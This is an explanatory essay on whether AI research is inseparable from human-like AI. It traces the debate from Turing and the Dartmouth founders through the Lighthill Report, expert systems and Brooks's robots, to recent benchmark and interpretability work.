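# Is AI research inseparable from human-like AI? The long-standing view and its critics

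## What does it mean to tie AI to human-like AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines with abilities people count as intelligent, such as reasoning, learning, planning and using language. Since the 1950s, many of its researchers have treated this as the same project as building a human-like machine. Others think this is a mistake. They argue that a machine can be intelligent, useful or far better than any person without resembling people, and that researchers who copy the human model will overlook better designs.

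The two sides often argue past each other, because "AI is inseparable from human-like AI" can mean at least four things:

- The definition claim: AI simply is the attempt to reproduce human intelligence in a machine.
- The method claim: machines will reach human-level ability only by working as human minds do.
- The measurement claim: people can judge machine intelligence only by comparing it with human intelligence.
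- The goal claim: human-like or human-level intelligence is what AI research should aim for.

The definition claim is about what a word means. The method claim is a prediction, and a single machine that achieved intelligence by another method would refute it. The measurement claim is about evidence, and the goal claim is about what is worth building. An argument can settle one of these claims without settling the other three.

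People do hold these claims separately. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, accepted some and rejected others in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He accepted the goal claim in its human-level form, writing that the ultimate effort is to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as people do. But he rejected the definition claim and the method claim. Asked whether AI is about simulating human intelligence, he answered "Sometimes but not always or even usually", and he thought researchers were free to use methods that nobody has observed in people. He partly accepted the measurement claim. He wrote that there was "not yet" a solid definition of intelligence that did not relate it to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. But he also considered the Turing test, in which a judge conversing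 in text tries to tell a machine from a person, one-sided, because a machine that passes is intelligent but an intelligent machine could still fail if it knew too little about people to imitate one.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, want researchers to aim at human-like processes, yet they grant that a system may reach human level "by means quite unlike ours". They object that defining intelligence by performance alone gives engineers no guidance on what to build. This is a reason to pursue human-like processes even if every other approach would also work.

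The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a blunter statement from a 1985 book by Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott, which says AI's ultimate goal is "to build a person, or, more humbly, an animal". The entry itself comes close to the measurement claim when it calls persons, and creatures with some of their powers, "the measure of AI", though it adds "at least at present".

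### Human-like and human-level

The goal claim stated above covers both human-level and human-like AI, which are different goals. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines a human-level machine as one that matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task. A human-like machine has a pattern of behaviour similar to people's. It makes the errors they make, is unsure where they are unsure, and gives answers distributed similarly to those of a human population. A program that does this may be human-like even if its accuracy is below human level. A program that solves mathematics problems correctly by methods foreign to human thought is human-level without being human-like.

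Once a machine is as accurate as people, making it more accurate also makes it less human-like, because each further gain removes a mistake that people would have made. Ying and colleagues note that copying human errors may be counterproductive for proving theorems or predicting protein structures. For questions with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny or an act morally permissible, they think a test has to use the spread of human responses as its standard.

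A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, usually by checking each response against a single correct label. A high score can be evidence that a system is human-level on those tasks, but it is little evidence that the system is human-like. Showing that would require a record of how people answered, including their wrong answers.

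Artificial general intelligence (AGI) also belongs on the human-level side. The label is contested, but it usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) recounts that ambitious early projects missed their declared goals, and mainstream researchers then turned to narrower, more practical tasks. Those who kept the original ambition gave it new names, including "human-level AI" and AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" range from the ability of an unskilled person to an ability beyond that of any person. A machine could meet either definition without thinking or making mistakes the way a person does.

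*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a set of tasks or a way of adding up abilities. This is a fair objection to treating AGI as a mathematical property, but it is weaker against comparing a specific system with a specific group of people on a specific task.

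### Three levels at which a machine can resemble a mind

A machine can also be human-like in one respect but not in another. The standard way to distinguish these respects comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is the problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to follow the rules that define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the procedure and the way the device represents numbers. The register might use decimal digits, add the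 rightmost column first and carry, but it could reach the same total in binary. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the register, with neurons in place of wires and transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a system can be human-like at one level but not at the next. Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by behaviour, which they place nearest to Marr's top level. Marr thought behaviour could also reveal the procedure behind it, because different procedures "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. Experiments on human perception persuaded him and Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use the procedure in their first model of stereo vision, although that model addressed the same problem as their second. Errors matter so much in the debate because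 shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared method than shared right answers are. Every correct method of addition, for example, gives the same sums.

According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), most current AI systems resemble minds in their output but not in the mechanisms that produce it. If so, evidence that a system behaves like a person has little bearing on the method claim.

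### Two maps of the definitions

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has the best-known classification of what researchers have meant by AI. It sorts definitions by whether the goal is a system that thinks or one that acts, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

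| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Systems that think like humans | Systems that think rationally |
| Acting | Systems that act like humans | Systems that act rationally |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names serious authors for every cell. The philosopher John Haugeland described AI as the effort to make "machines with minds" and wanted systems that think like humans. Alan Turing's test is the leading example of acting like humans. Patrick Winston defended thinking rationally, and Russell and Norvig themselves favour acting rationally. The split between the columns is close to Jordan and Russell's distinction, in *Computational Intelligence*, between AI as the engineering of intelligent machines and AI as the scientific modelling of human intelligence.

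The definition claim implies that only the left-hand column is really AI. This fits poorly with how the field describes itself, since the definition in its most widely used textbook is in the right-hand column. Russell has also given that definition a mathematical form. A perfectly rational agent is the function *f* that maximises *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*), where *E* is a class of environments, *U* is a measure of performance and *V* is the agent's expected score. The formula doesn't refer to humans, although somebody still has to choose *U*. Engineers can rarely build such an agent, so Russell's practical target is the best program that a given machine can run.

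The grid has no cell for human-level AI as such. A machine that equals people by foreign methods is not faithful to human thought, and it need not be ideally rational either. Wang has a finer list that does make room for it. He describes a person and a computer alike as a stream of inputs, a series of internal states and a stream of actions, and then distinguishes five ways in which the computer might resemble the person:

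- In structure: inputs, internal states and actions all correspond, as in a simulation of the brain.
- In behaviour: inputs and actions correspond, whatever happens inside. The Turing test belongs here.
- In capability: given a similar problem, the machine produces a similar solution.
- In function: the machine performs the same kinds of operation, such as reasoning, planning or learning, in turning a problem into an answer.
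- In principle: one general rule relates the whole of a system's experience to the whole of its conduct, and the rule is similar in both.

Defining intelligence by resemblance to humans in structure or behaviour ties it too closely to human biology and culture; an intelligent extraterrestrial would presumably fail the Turing test. Defining it by capability leaves open which problems require intelligence, and people tend to decide that a problem doesn't require it once a program solves it. Work on separate functions has split the field into parts that do not fit together. Many researchers doubt that intelligence has a general principle, but Wang pursues one anyway, defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

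Wang also denies that the five lead to the same goal. Even an exact simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. He borrows a comparison with flight, in which "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both possible engineering goals, but an engineer who confuses them will reject good aircraft. If the only way to get intelligence turned out to be doing exactly what the brain does, Wang would conclude that AI was an ill-conceived idea and that researchers should speak of brain modelling instead.

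Part of the definition claim still holds. All five of Wang's resemblances are to people, and he accepts that a definition of intelligence that didn't fit a normal human being would be about something else. But he also requires that the definition not fit only humans.

### A calculator, a chess engine and a chatbot

Three familiar machines show how far the claims come apart.

Pocket calculators do arithmetic in a human-like way. Marr observed that most work directly in decimal digits, whereas general-purpose computers convert to binary. Yet few people would call a calculator intelligent, so reproducing a piece of human thinking is not enough to make something AI. The calculator doesn't support the method claim either, since a binary computer gets the same answers. We can check a calculator's answers against arithmetic without testing people, and it is useful because it avoids human mistakes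 such as forgetting to carry.

Chess engines are a harder case for those who tie AI to people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997. McCarthy complained that it had substituted computation for understanding, using many millions of times as much computation as a human player needs. Still, its win means the method claim is false for chess. Defenders of the claim can answer that playing one board game well is far from general ability. The measurement claim also fails for chess, because engines can earn their rankings by playing one another.

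Chess also allows an unusually clear test of the goal claim. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues used one neural-network design for two purposes. (A neural network is a web of simple numerical units whose connections change during training.) Trained on games that an engine played against itself, the design added more than 100 points of playing strength to Leela Chess Zero, which went on to win tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion among engines. Trained on games between people, and given the players' ratings, it became Maia-3, which correctly predicts a human's move 57.1% of the time. To do well on weak players, Maia-3 has to predict their blunders. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model that also took account of time was more accurate than Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 when players were critically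 short of time. Strength and human-likeness were separate goals, and which one the researchers achieved depended largely on the training data.

The chatbot is the most confusing of the three. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of human writing to predict what text comes next. Developers usually then train it further with feedback and reward. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) repeats the description "super-autocomplete" as a first approximation. Since the model learns from human writing, one might expect it to work as people do.

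Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. Researchers at the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, traced what happened inside one of its smaller models as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When a user asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. The calculator adds much as a schoolchild does, whereas Claude only explains addition that way, though the tracing method captures just a fraction of the model's computation.

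Language models' mistakes, though, can look more human. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong answers to visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The answers came from more than 1,700 people and from language models that work through a problem before responding. For each error, the researchers searched for a small change to a correct program that would reproduce it exactly. They succeeded for about half the errors they considered, both human and machine. Both groups oversimplified, settled on rules that fitted only some of the examples, and misjudged how features of the puzzle depended on one another. By Marr's reasoning, this is some evidence that people and models go wrong in the same way, but it is limited because the programs describe the rule a solver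 applied and don't show how the solver arrived at it.

Whether a chatbot should be human-like depends on the job. Ying and colleagues point out that people find it easier to work with a partner whose reasoning they can anticipate, and that researchers simulating human subjects need a model that makes the mistakes those subjects would make. But someone who asks a chatbot to check a proof needs it to catch mistakes that people miss.

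## Did the founders set out to copy the human mind?

Some of the people who started the field in the 1950s did, at times, set out to copy the human mind. But in most of the proposals, programs and recollections the founders left, humans are a standard for judging machines rather than a design to copy. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came closest to using the mind as a design, yet for some years they would not call their work artificial intelligence.

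### Turing's game and Turing's child

The oldest founding text is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which gives the version people know today, with one machine and one person.

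Turing had the answers typed to hide voices and bodies, because he wanted to test intellectual abilities apart from physical ones. The questions can be about almost anything. His sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds over the sum and gives an answer that is too low by 100, as a person might. Turing assumed the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a person naturally would, and an instant, correct sum would reveal that it was a machine.

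The figure of 30 per cent of interrogators fooled, often treated as the pass mark, comes from a forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with storage for a billion binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Under the game's rules, the standard is that interrogators should be wrong as often with the computer as they are when the players are a man and a woman. Turing never estimated how often that is.

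Turing also raised the main objection to his own test, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a machine can't think, although passing is evidence that it can. McCarthy later complained that the test is one-sided, which Turing had already conceded in 1950. That concession is incompatible with a strict measurement claim, because it allows for thinking that a comparison with people would miss.

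Later critics attacked the game as a target for research. Turing did treat it as one, since he ended the paper with a plan for winning it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that at this rate some sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would be simple, and then teaching it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation to correct it.

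The teacher would train the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. These signals carry little information, so the teacher would also need to give orders in some symbolic language. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

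Turing proposed the child machine to save labour, although it looks like a commitment to the method claim. He didn't mind if the machine lacked legs or eyes, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Computers and nervous systems both use electricity, but Turing concluded that this could have no theoretical importance, because Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. He suggested that anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function", which in Marr's terms means looking above the level of physical machinery. Turing hoped machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He did not know whether to begin with chess or with sense organs and English lessons, and recommended trying both.

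Turing's paper probably had little influence on the Americans who named the field. In a 1988 review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy recalled that around 1979 he asked a panel of pioneers who had read the paper early in their AI work, and nobody said they had. By his account, it became well known only after James Newman reprinted it in a 1956 anthology.

### What the Dartmouth proposal asked for

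McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject for two months in 1956. John McCarthy was then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, and Marvin Minsky was a research fellow at Harvard. The other two signatories were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory.

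They based the study on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They used "simulate" to mean reproducing what something does in a program, which is broader than imitating a person. Under their first topic, for example, they wrote that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. The conjecture is only about what is possible. Someone could accept it and still think that the best way to build an intelligent machine is to ignore people altogether. It therefore does not amount to any of the four claims, although the goal claim would make little sense if the conjecture were false.

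The proposal refers to humans more plainly in its aims. The group wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They aimed for human-level ability but left the method open.

Some of the seven topics concern human thought, and others don't. The four introduced the topic of language by speculating that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Under "neuron nets" they asked how a set of hypothetical neurons could form concepts. But the topic they called the theory of the size of a calculation is pure mathematics. A computer can solve some problems by trying every possible answer, which is inefficient. To determine how inefficient, researchers need a measure of the complexity of functions and of the devices that calculate them. This work doesn't depend on human psychology, and neither does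 making full use of a computer's capacity or self-improvement, which the four thought researchers could study abstractly.

Rochester wanted a machine to show originality, and in his individual statement he described two approaches he considered reasonable. One was to find out how the brain produces originality and copy that. The other was to take a class of problems that need originality and look for a way to write a program that solves them. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually, but that nobody could tell which would be quicker.

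Rochester had worked mostly on the brain, using a computer to simulate nets of neurons and test a theory of how the brain forms concepts. His first experiments led him to revise details of the theory, and a second set was under way. But he had come to think that too many links between neuron activity and problem solving were still unknown, so he planned to try writing a problem-solving program next. Before the summer began, then, one of the four proposers had already tried imitating the brain and was turning to the alternative for practical reasons.

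The sentence people often quote as the founders' definition comes from a different document. McCarthy put it at the head of a mailing list he circulated after the summer. It sets researchers the task of building a machine whose conduct "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, prints it alongside the proposal, but notes that it is missing from the copy kept by Ray Solomonoff, who attended the whole summer. The definition uses human judgements about human conduct to decide what counts as intelligent, which is a mild version of the measurement claim. It doesn't restrict how the machine produces the behaviour or require that any person has ever behaved that way. A chess move that no human player would find still qualifies if people would call a human who found it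 intelligent.

### Was the name a piece of marketing?

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the name was a marketing term from its first use. In Bender's account, the proposers needed a label that would cover a diverse set of problems, appeal to a funder, and distance them from cybernetics, the field associated with Norbert Wiener that studies control and feedback in animals and machines. Bender adds that by calling their premise a conjecture, they avoided having to support it or define its terms.

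McCarthy's own recollections confirm the part about cybernetics. In the 1988 review, he wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought the field's focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to follow Wiener nor to argue with him. The historian Thomas Haigh (2023) supports the part about marketing in *Conjoined Twins*. He writes that AI "began as a brand", which researchers at a few elite institutions used to attach their work to lofty goals, win funding and strengthen their position within computer science.

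McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) qualifies this by attributing his choice of name partly to irritation. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, and Shannon had wanted a modest title that did not mention machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so he chose a name for the summer project that would "nail the flag to the mast". Solomonoff thinks he also liked that the name did not commit the group to automata theory or cybernetics.

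It had mixed results as a sales pitch. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, doubted that money would be available for such a visionary project, and the foundation granted $7,500. But McCarthy believed that the summer project and its name helped him and Minsky win enthusiasm for the AI laboratory they proposed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958.

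A label that attracts money can also describe what people want to do. But Bender is right that the word "intelligence" is poor evidence of a shared programme. The Dartmouth participants disagreed about the name. According to a history quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, they argued over "cybernetics", "automata studies" and other candidates. Newell and Simon, who were among the founders working hardest to model human thought, resisted the name that many people now read as a promise to reproduce it, and used "complex information processing" for some years.

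### Newell and Simon compare programs with people

Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Simon told students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, although they had so far only worked through the program on paper. The Logic Theorist searched for a proof in a tree whose branches were sequences of possible steps. It could also work backwards from a hoped-for result B by looking for a known result "A implies B" and then trying to prove A. The tree quickly grows too large to search in full, so the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard unpromising branches.

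Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was a more deliberate attempt at cognitive simulation, which means writing programs to model how people think and checking them against human behaviour. Newell and Simon recorded students who talked aloud as they solved logic problems, and used the recordings to work out a procedure they called means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state of the problem with the goal and picks out a difference. It then looks in a table for an operation that tends to reduce differences of that kind. If it can't yet apply the operation, it sets a new goal of meeting the operation's conditions and repeats the routine.

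Newell and Simon illustrated the procedure with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so the parent's new goal is to get it working. It needs a battery, so the parent can telephone a repair shop, which has batteries.

To test the program as a model of human thinking, they gave it a problem that a student had also attempted, which was to turn one logical formula into another using a fixed list of rules. In a comparison published in 1961, they set the program's trace, a printed record of its goals and operations, beside a transcript of the student's remarks. The program and the student pursued many of the same goals and tried many of the same rules. But the student applied one rule to both halves of the formula together, while the program dealt with them separately. The student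 then remarked that it would have been better to change only the left half, and the program had no means of correcting itself by hindsight.

Newell and Simon thought the fit was good enough for a first approximation to a theory of this kind of thinking. That seems fair, but one student working on one kind of puzzle is little evidence about thought in general. Newell and Simon had also designed the program using similar recordings, so they could expect some agreement. Their test of human-likeness was still more demanding than Turing's game, because it compared the steps and false starts as well as the answers. The approach did less well as engineering. Haigh notes that the techniques worked startlingly well on textbook logic but disappointed when Newell and Simon extended them to other problems.

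### Samuel and McCarthy

The only other participant at Dartmouth with results from a working program was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who was teaching a computer to play checkers. Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up weighted features, such as which side had more pieces. It learned by adjusting the weights so that its immediate score for a position came closer to the score it obtained by looking further ahead. Samuel used knowledge of the game to choose the features, but the learning procedure needed no theory of how a human player thinks.

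Ray Solomonoff's notes on a talk Samuel gave in August 1956, which Grace Solomonoff reproduces, describe Samuel as "entirely interested in the learning problem, not so much in checkers". When Samuel published the work in 1959, he described it as programming a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning if a human or an animal did it. This applies the mailing-list definition to a single ability. He also reported that a program could learn to play better than its author, which a faithful copy of the author's play could not do.

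In 2007 McCarthy made this attitude part of his definition of AI, calling it "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines" without limiting it to methods observed in living things. He defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and thought people, many animals and some machines had it in varying kinds and degrees. Much as Rochester had in 1955, he divided AI research into two lines. One studies humans and imitates their psychology or physiology. The other studies common-sense facts and the problems that the world presents to anyone trying to achieve a goal. McCarthy expected both to succeed eventually, but complained that both seemed to be progressing slowly.

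By 2007, McCarthy had held something like this definition for decades. His 1971 draft, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, treats the two subjects in its title as separate fields. His section of the 1955 proposal is also consistent with the definition, because it draws on how people use language but does not propose to model people. He observed that the human mind apparently uses language to handle complicated matters, and that English has useful properties that formal languages lacked, such as letting its speakers refer to themselves. He concluded that somebody should design an artificial language with the same properties for computers.

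McCarthy's account of the other founders is less reliable. In the 1988 review he wrote that the Dartmouth group considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, and that Newell and Simon were the only participants who studied it. This may be true of behaviour, but it omits the founders' interest in the brain. The 1955 proposal describes Shannon's plan to work on brain models and Rochester's testing of a theory of how the brain forms concepts, and Minsky had written a doctoral thesis on neural nets and "the Brain Model Problem". Haigh also disagrees with McCarthy, and counts the hope of shedding light on human cognition among the ideas that gave rise to AI.

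### Which claims did they share?

The founders shared the goal of matching human abilities. Turing and the Dartmouth proposers stated this goal outright, and Samuel pursued it for one ability. Newell and Simon also aimed for human-like thought, since they wanted to explain how people think as well as build a capable machine.

There is little sign that the founders thought AI had to work the way the human mind does. Turing, Rochester and McCarthy each described one approach that imitated people and one that did not, and each was willing to see both tried. Newell and Simon came closest to requiring human methods in 1976, when they proposed that anything with general intelligence must be a system that manipulates symbols. But a machine could meet that requirement by manipulating symbols in ways that no person does.

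McCarthy explicitly rejected the definition claim, and the others did not need it. They did share a looser habit of using human abilities to mark out the subject, and this is the part of the measurement claim that fits them best. Haigh shows that this habit affected which computer activities counted as thinking. In 1949 the popular writer Edmund Berkeley had called any machine a mechanical brain if it handled information and could flexibly control the order of its own operations. By that standard, every computer could already think. The founders of AI reserved the word "thinking" for activities that people could manage but programmers found difficult, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. Simon held that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem, but not when it processed a payroll. Haigh points out that the territory of AI therefore shrank whenever ordinary programming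 caught up with another human skill.

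## Has the field kept to that aim?

The founders wanted machines that could match human abilities, but most of their successors have worked on something narrower. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, AI researchers mainly built programs for particular tasks and judged them by how well they performed, while a minority kept human-level or human-like AI as their goal. The broader goal has since returned under the name AGI, but when researchers had to choose in a 2025 survey, most did not put it first.

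### Lighthill divides the field

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was getting so many requests for AI funding that its chairman asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, to assess the field. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and talking and writing to researchers. The council published his survey with comments from four other scientists, a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

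Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motives and gave each kind a letter:

- Category A is advanced automation, which replaces people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters or inferring the structure of a chemical compound.
- Category C is computer-based study of the central nervous system. Researchers build models of the brain or mind and compare them with biological and psychological data.
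- Category B is the bridge between the two, and its basic activity is building robots. By "robot" Lighthill meant a device that mimics some human functions without trying to replace people in any useful work.

Lighthill thought A and C each had a clear aim but had more in common with neighbouring fields than with each other. A, automation, belongs with computer science and control engineering, while C, modelling the nervous system, belongs with neurobiology and psychology. Both use words such as "learning" and "pattern recognition", but he warned that this may exaggerate the overlap, because getting a machine to do something useful need not resemble finding out how a brain does it. If there had been only A and C, he would have funded and housed them separately. The case for a single field called AI therefore depended on the bridge between them. He reported a widespread feeling that the bridge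 work had produced even more disappointing results than A and C, and that nobody had given good reasons for doing it. He suspected that robots were popular partly because of the old fascination with artificial people in stories such as *Frankenstein*.

This was an early official argument that AI and the study of human intelligence are separable. Lighthill thought the imitation of human functions held the field together, but he judged it the field's weakest part. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, the brain studies would join psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the imitation of human functions that had linked the two. The survey led Britain's academic establishment, including the council itself, to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

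In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out AI's main scientific activity, which is to study how to represent information and solve problems, independently of any application and of how humans or animals do it. He thought the methods depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". People and machines must both pick out what is relevant from all their experience and break problems into parts they can consider separately.

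Lighthill had cited automatic landing systems for aircraft as a case where conventional engineering had beaten AI. McCarthy answered that these systems had radio signals to fix the aircraft's position and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI. This example gives the field a subject of its own, which is acting in environments that nobody has prepared for the machine. That subject has no special connection with people.

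The two men disagreed about whether AI was a field but agreed that automation and the study of humans were different things. McCarthy had the stronger argument about the missing category but was less successful in predicting what the problems would require. He expected that master-level chess would require programs that recognise "chess ideas", as strong players do, and he bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978. He lost the bet, and in 1983 a machine called Belle reached master level mainly by searching faster.

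The commentators in the council's volume also disagreed. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the middle category as basic research into intelligence with its own aims. Christopher Longuet-Higgins valued the work chiefly for what it could teach about the human mind, and proposed calling it cognitive science. Roger Needham, a computer scientist, thought the label "artificial intelligence" was harmful because it grouped together very different activities. In June 1973 Lighthill debated the findings on BBC television with McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory and Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh.

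Lighthill's forecast was half right. Much of what he called automation became ordinary software, and much of the modelling moved into psychology and neuroscience. But 25 years later, AI was still a separate field, and people were still building robots that mimicked human functions.

### Borrowed names and borrowed knowledge

McCarthy complained that AI research suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and writes a paper about it without identifying the mechanism that made it work. Drew McDermott made a related complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), that programmers were naming parts of their programs after human faculties and then taking the names as descriptions. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, both the programmer and readers will tend to assume that it understands something. McDermott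 called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the procedure G0034 to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it does any understanding. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement, and offered the drab replacement "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

McDermott was objecting to claims of progress towards human-like AI that rested on vocabulary, not to the goal itself. Nine years later, he co-authored the textbook that named building a person as AI's ultimate goal. His objection also calls for caution in using the field's own words as evidence of what it was trying to do, because a program called a "reasoner" or a "planner" may have little to do with human reasoning or planning.

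Expert systems, which dominated applied AI in the late 1970s and 1980s, show how far practice had moved from that aim. These programs gave specialist advice by applying rules collected from human experts. The best known is MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s. It had several hundred rules linking facts about a patient to possible infections, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. To test a diagnosis, it looked for rules that would establish it, then for rules that would establish their conditions, and asked the doctor for any facts it couldn't derive. In a blinded evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatments for ten meningitis cases acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of the Stanford faculty.

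MYCIN therefore performed at a human level on a very narrow task, using knowledge that came from people. But people could find it useful without believing that doctors think by chaining numbered rules, and its builders tested its advice, not whether it reasoned like a doctor. Lighthill had been disappointed that programs succeeded only when somebody put in detailed knowledge of the subject, but the builders of expert systems made that their method. British funders returned to AI in the early 1980s under the heading "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which doesn't mention people.

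Researchers in this period often complained that a task stopped counting as AI once a program could do it. As the computer scientist Larry Tesler put it, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Lighthill's list of advanced automation supports this. It includes recognising printed characters and finding the shortest path through a network, and few people now think of document scanners or route planners as AI.

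A survey of what people call AI will therefore understate how much of the field's work succeeded on narrow tasks. AI can also look like a pursuit of human ability even in years when few researchers were pursuing that ability as a whole. The reclassification is sometimes justified, though. People thought chess required general intelligence, and they learned that it didn't when a program played well without it.

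### Brooks starts with insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to both the original goal and what had replaced it. He began *Intelligence without representation* (1991) by recalling that AI had set out to replicate human-level intelligence. By then, he wrote, no one talked about replicating "the full gamut of human intelligence" any more. Researchers had retreated into subproblems such as representing knowledge or understanding language, assuming that somebody would one day fit the pieces together.

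Brooks didn't think the pieces would fit together. He argued that human-level intelligence was too complicated and too poorly understood for anyone to know what the right pieces were. Researchers working on isolated pieces could also quietly do the hard part themselves. For example, a program that reasons about chairs and bananas receives a description of a room from a person who has already decided what the objects are and which facts matter. Brooks thought making those decisions was most of intelligence.

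Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and animals that could move, sense their surroundings and survive took most of the time since then to evolve. Writing and expert knowledge arrived in the last few thousand years. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can perceive and act, and that researchers should begin with something like an insect.

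Brooks's robots had no central model of the world. Each had several layers of control that connected its sensors to its motors. The lowest layer of one early robot kept it from hitting things, a second made it wander, and a third made it detect distant places and head for them. Brooks built and tested each layer in a real environment before adding the next. A higher layer could override a lower one while the lower one kept running. Another of his robots walked on six legs, and one roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans.

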